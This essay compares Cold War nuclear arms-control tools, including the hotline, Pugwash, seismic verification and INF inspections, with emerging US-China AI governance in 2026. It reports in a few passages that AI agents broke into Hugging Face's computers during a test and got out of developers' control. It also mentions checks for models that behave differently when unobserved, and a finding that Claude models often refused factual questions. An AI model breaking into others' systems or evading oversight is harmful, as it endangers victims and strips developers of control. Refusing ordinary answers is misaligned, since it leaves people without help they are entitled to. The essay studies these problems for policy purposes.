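| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Rivals could stumble into nuclear war | Direct line between Washington and Moscow, June 1963 | Partial test ban, August 1963 |
| Break-ins by AI agents, 2026 | Developers could lose control of their systems during tests | Voluntary accord and non-binding international call, September 2026 | None by December 2026 |

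A crisis can speed up an agreement that is nearly ready, but it can't replace years of technical work. The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis within ten months partly because negotiators had been working on it since 1958 and knew where they disagreed and which tests they could detect from a distance. After Hiroshima, by contrast, officials were inventing the idea of international control as they went along.

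Rivals do not always need a crisis to accept limits. The missile agreements of 1972 came ten years after the Cuban missile crisis, and rising costs, satellites and the balance of forces were more immediate reasons to negotiate. The naval limits of 1922 followed a world war, but no sudden disaster at sea prompted them.

The AI incidents of 2026 were much less visible than either nuclear event. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents left no ruined city and led to no public stand-off between governments. It mainly alarmed people who understood how the agents had got out. Even the Finnish and Norwegian call, which cited such break-ins, asked governments only to explore a new institution.

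At first, companies did more than governments. OpenAI's pause and the White House accord were both voluntary. The United States and China also agreed to hold talks on AI, but none of these steps set a binding limit on how powerful a company's models may be.

It is too early to call this a failure, since the first test ban came 18 years after Hiroshima. The comparison with 1946 is still uncomfortable, because the UN set up a commission that included both great powers within six months of the bomb, and it achieved nothing.

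How governments interpret the break-ins may matter more than how frightening they were. OpenAI's November proposal to tie limits to reliable monitoring presents the incidents as evidence that racing endangers whoever is racing. A defence ministry reading the same reports could instead see a reason to want more such agents, because they worked together well and quickly got into someone else's computers.

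## How rivals who distrusted each other made agreements work

The United States and the Soviet Union made most of their nuclear agreements while each expected the other to cheat if it could. Their negotiators accepted this distrust and looked for arrangements that would still be useful if the other side was lying, such as a message line that revealed no secrets or a measurement that each side could make with its own instruments. Several of these arrangements now have AI counterparts, although some have only been announced.

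### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, one long letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. Two days later, the Soviet government announced on Radio Moscow that it accepted a settlement, because a broadcast was faster than diplomatic cable. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened at the end of August.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow connected teleprinters rather than telephones, so leaders had to put their messages in writing. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the recipient. Each also made the code tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy. The coding machines were a commercial model, so neither government exposed its own ciphers. Operators sent test messages every hour to make sure the line worked.

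Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the hotline in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. They exchanged about twenty messages in six days. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards it were going to investigate, not to join the war. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could compare the message with what its own sailors saw.

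A hotline doesn't stop leaders from lying. In December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to Moscow to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, which Carter publicly called untrue. A hotline works best when both leaders want to avoid war and the recipient can check the sender's account.

In 1971, the two powers also promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. From 1988, permanently staffed centres in both capitals handled routine notices, and this daily contact meant staff knew whom to call when something went wrong. Under New START, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 of these notices.

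### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) matches the White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Xinhua writes "artificial intelligence".

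Both governments said the next exchange would take place by November. The Taiwanese report 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as the 27th. Whether the exchange took place is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer communication on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But the presidents had only an hour and also had to discuss trade and Taiwan, so their meeting was no substitute for the promised working meeting.

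The channel was also unfinished. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in November that the two countries were still establishing it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu asking whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. The same article cites LaRoche's point that if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it wasn't attacking.

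A government can only tell a rival what it knows. In the 1960s, the American and Soviet governments owned the weapons they exchanged messages about, but private companies run the AI systems. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. They would then need technical staff to handle the messages and an agreed threshold for sending them. He expects that one likely reason for a message would be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission.

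The Hugging Face attack shows why domestic reporting has to come first. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the US government would have had nothing useful to tell Beijing for a week. California's law would then have allowed OpenAI up to 15 more days to tell the state, unless someone was in imminent danger.

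Chinese negotiators seem to want stricter terms than the old hotline had. According to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to Chinese state television, the November round might have settled which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government didn't report. The last item would be hard to enforce, because a government that conceals an accident will also deny having anything to report.

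A hotline also fails if one side won't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. In August 2022, China had cancelled several military talks with the United States in protest at an American politician's visit to Taiwan. These episodes are a better guide to the AI channel than the Moscow line is, because they involve the same two governments. The two governments could protect the channel by having technical staff exchange routine messages every week, so that using it in a crisis would need no political decision.

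The Shenzhen meeting also produced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced it on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Without a text, the two sides have no shared wording to refer to if they disagree about what counts as a "major" military operation.

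Relations in late 2026 were at least good enough for the presidents to keep meeting. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the American government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Chinese ministries objected, but the summit went ahead. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could bear, VOA reported.

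### Pugwash and the sealed seismometers

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear dangers. Regular meetings followed. Participants spoke for themselves and not for their governments, so they could explore an idea without making an official offer. The Soviet authorities limited this freedom by approving who went, but this also made the meetings more useful, because Soviet scientists could report back to officials. Some Americans were just as well connected. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow meeting of 1960 weeks before he became Kennedy's science adviser.

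At a scientists' conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed placing sealed, automatic seismometers on each other's territory to record possible nuclear tests. The instruments would need few foreign visitors, which partly addressed Soviet concerns about spying. That December, Khrushchev took up the idea and offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil. The two sides still failed to agree on a comprehensive test ban, because the United States wanted more on-site inspections than Khrushchev would allow.

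Private talks can also mislead. In the same letter, Khrushchev wrote that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet official that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American proposal, but the Americans treated his number as an opening bid. This risk was lower at Pugwash because participants wrote down what they agreed on and had no authority to make offers.

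The nearest AI counterpart is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together leading Western and Chinese computer scientists since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. An account linked to Chinese state television reported in 2026 that people in unofficial US-China talks thought cooperation was more likely than they had a few months earlier.

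These talks have the scientific standing that Pugwash had, but less access to knowledge of the newest systems, much of which is held by companies that forbid staff to discuss it. American export rules can also treat a technical conversation with a foreign citizen as an export, although they exempt published research. Participants can therefore discuss general dangers easily, but may need permission to discuss how a monitoring device would work on a current chip.

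### Twenty years of seismic tests

The Group of Scientific Experts began work in Geneva in July 1976, after a Swedish proposal. Governments appointed its members, so it was more official than Pugwash, but its task was limited to designing and testing a worldwide system for exchanging earthquake data. Its instructions excluded any judgment on whether the system would be good enough to verify a test ban. This let specialists work together even though their governments disagreed about whether to have a ban.

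The group's first large test ran for two months in 1984 and involved 37 countries. Stations sent short summaries of each signal, including its arrival time and strength, over the telegraph network that weather services used. The experts found that summaries weren't enough to locate many events reliably, so in 1991 they tested a system that exchanged the full recordings. A third test began in January 1995 and ran almost continuously. By the time states signed the test-ban treaty in September 1996, a prototype of its network already existed, and the diplomats knew what it could detect.

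In his War on the Rocks article, Daley calls the group an imperfect model for AI because it took two decades and worked within existing arms-control institutions. He suggests that AI testing could begin with parallel national or unofficial exercises. Chip makers, cloud companies, laboratories and independent scientists would examine what a monitoring system can detect, what confidential information it reveals and how quickly it gives warning.

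Some of this has started among allies. A network of government AI safety institutes, launched in 2024, had run three joint tests by mid-2025, comparing how different teams measured the same models. China wasn't a member, and the tests examined how models behave, not whether a country is hiding a training run. A monitoring group could borrow the network's staff and working habits, but the network lacks the participation of a rival, which made the Geneva group valuable.

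Panda and McKeon's proposed exchange between verification experts would be a smaller and faster step. They praise the technical work on AI verification, but warn that the researchers behind it may struggle to turn it into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions. People who have negotiated inspection rules could show AI engineers which details governments fight over, and the engineers could explain which nuclear methods make no sense for chips. The exchange needs a little money, a host and employers willing to release their staff, all of which are available now, at least within the United States and its allies.

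Such an exchange would do more good if it included Chinese specialists. The participants might begin with a task as narrow as the Geneva group's, such as agreeing on how to count the calculations in a training run. They could do this without having to say whether training runs should have a limit.

### Measuring a rival's explosion

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. The American Senate didn't approve the treaty for years, partly because officials doubted they could check Soviet compliance. They said a distant seismic estimate might be wrong by a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test could look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, but many seismologists thought the Americans were misreading how Soviet rock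 carried shock waves.

Private scientists were the first to breach Soviet secrecy. In July 1986, Americans from an environmental group worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The authorities later made them switch off the instruments during Soviet tests, but foreigners were now working in a region that had been closed to them.

The governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed the force of the explosion to within about 30 percent. Seismologists recorded the same explosions from a distance.

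Neither side trusted the other's figures, but the experiment worked because each had its own equipment at the site and could compare two methods. Devices also blocked the electrical signals from the first instant of the explosion, because those signals might have revealed the weapon's design. In 1990, the two governments signed new rules that combined the methods, and the treaty finally took effect that December.

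An AI version would be fairly cheap. Two governments could write a training program together, so both knew how many operations it needed, and each could run it in its own data centre while visitors from the other tried to measure that number. Ten thousand chips drawing 700 watts each for eighteen days would use about 3,000 megawatt-hours. One team could estimate the number of operations from an electricity meter, and another from signed records on the chips. The meter alone might mislead them, since chips answering customers' questions also draw a lot of power. The experiment would show how large this error was before anyone wrote a limit into a treaty.

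OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried something simpler, running their own safety tests on each other's released models with some safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August 2025. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than it had expected to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, up to 70 percent of the time in one test. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Each company learned about a weakness that its own tests might have underrated.

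The two companies needed only ordinary customer access with a few changes, so they exposed little. This made the exchange easy to arrange but limited its value, because neither could test the other's unreleased models, which may be the ones that escape during training. A fuller counterpart to the 1988 experiment would let a rival, or someone the rival chose, measure an unreleased system.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

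The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty. From July 1988, the treaty let each side send inspectors to the other's bases. The inspectors named the site they wanted to see only after arriving in the country, and the host then had nine hours to get them there. Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors beside one of the other's factories. Americans watched the gate of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, where they could X-ray containers large enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

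Each government had a reason to treat the other's inspectors well, because its own inspectors could be mistreated in return. The two sides still quarreled at times. In March 1990, the Soviet side moved several missiles out of Votkinsk before the Americans had X-rayed them, because it objected to the machine. The two governments settled the matter within weeks, and neither ended the treaty over it.

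The online essay *If you can't trust then verify* cites this arrangement, which it says lasted two decades, as proof that rivals can keep a treaty without trust. The inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, but Americans stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under a later agreement on long-range missiles. The superpowers learned how to do inspections with medium-range missiles, which they were giving up anyway. Baker points out that they accepted inspections for these missiles before they accepted them for the more important long-range ones.

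In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. He committed Anthropic to the first step, the evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would match this commitment. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" without committing his company to anything.

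An evaluator embedded in a company can learn about accidents during training, models that only staff use, and tests that the company would rather not publish. Outside testers who receive a finished model a few weeks before release would miss most of this. The July break-in happened during a test, so an embedded evaluator might have seen the warning signs.

The inspectors at Votkinsk worked for a rival government, and a treaty fixed their rights. An evaluator embedded in an AI company is there by invitation, and the company may decide what the evaluator sees, pay for the work and end the arrangement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has normally moved its resident inspectors at power stations after at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. AI evaluators would need safeguards too: secure funding, access that the company couldn't quietly reduce, and the right to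 take a serious concern to a regulator.

Pledges also last longer when outsiders can see whether companies are keeping them. In November 1958, the nuclear powers stopped testing without any treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a series of tests that must have taken months to prepare, and the Americans, who had not prepared as thoroughly, felt deceived. Outsiders can tell whether evaluators have desks at Anthropic and OpenAI. A promise to slow down would be harder to check, like the test moratorium, because a company could prepare its next training run while keeping its products unchanged. Companies would also need legal advice before agreeing on pace, since American competition law generally forbids rivals to restrict output together.

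### Sharing a lock without showing the bomb

Jeffrey Ding found that simple nuclear safety measures were easier to share with rivals than complex ones. This is easiest to see in the history of the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code.

Trager (2022) writes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that the United States shared the technology for locks that prevent unauthorised arming of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, sharing even the idea helped a great deal, because a country with good engineers could then design its own locks. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described them in a public speech in December 1962. Washington lost little by sharing the idea, because Americans were also safer if a Soviet officer couldn't fire a missile on his own.

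Later locks were part of a weapon's internal electronics, so explaining them fully meant explaining part of how the weapon worked. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had refused to share the technology with China for this reason. After 2001, American officials had the same concern about sharing it with Pakistan, and Pakistanis feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. The United States gave Pakistan other help instead, including training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites.

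Fear of spying could also end cooperation that was going well. American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear material in the 1990s and demonstrated their methods in Beijing in 1998. The programme stopped after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

AI safety methods vary in the same way. A company can publish the idea of testing whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, and any competent rival can build its own version. Sharing a filter against biological weapons may mean sharing the dangerous questions used to train it. Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". An exchange limited to methods would resemble McNaughton's speech and should be possible. 财新网's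 *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, also suggests that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before release.

Software may partly address Pakistan's worry about a hidden switch. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which all parties inspected the code and then ran it on private data from several organisations, without any organisation having to show its data to the others. Such a program can be written to keep only its answer, whereas human inspectors remember what they see on a visit.

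But these participants wanted the demonstration to succeed. A hostile government might tamper with the computer running the code, or find a flaw in the code and keep it secret. The method is ready for use between cautious partners, such as a company and its regulator, but would need much harsher testing before rival states relied on it.

### How long the arrangements took

| Arrangement | Starting point | Result | Time |
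|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Line opened, August 1963 | 10 months |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Agreement to hold it, December 1987 | Test limit in force, December 1990 | 3 years |
| Pugwash | First meeting, July 1957 | Khrushchev offered sealed seismometers, December 1962 | 5 years 5 months |
| INF inspections | Talks began, November 1981 | First inspections, July 1988 | 6 years 7 months |
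| Group of Scientific Experts | First meeting, July 1976 | Test-ban treaty signed, September 1996 | 20 years |

Developers need fewer chips every year to get the same result, so even the three years of the Joint Verification Experiment would be uncomfortably long for AI. By the time inspectors had perfected a way to find large groups of chips, they might need to find much smaller ones.

Yet most of the delay in the nuclear cases was political. The seismologists' first worldwide test lasted two months, and they waited years for governments to want a treaty. Once serious negotiations began in 1994, diplomats finished the text in under three years. Engineers can repeat a software test within days, so an AI programme could get through many rounds in the time the seismologists needed for one. Faster testing wouldn't speed up everything, because legislatures would still have to pass laws requiring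 companies to report incidents, and officials would need time to learn whether the people at the other end of a direct line give reliable answers.

Governments could save time by starting with systems they no longer need to protect, as the superpowers did with medium-range missiles. An American and a Chinese team might measure the training of a model several years out of date, on chips that both countries already own, which would reveal little about either country's current work. They would have to repeat this with each new generation of chips, because a method that measures one kind of data centre accurately may fail in a newer one.
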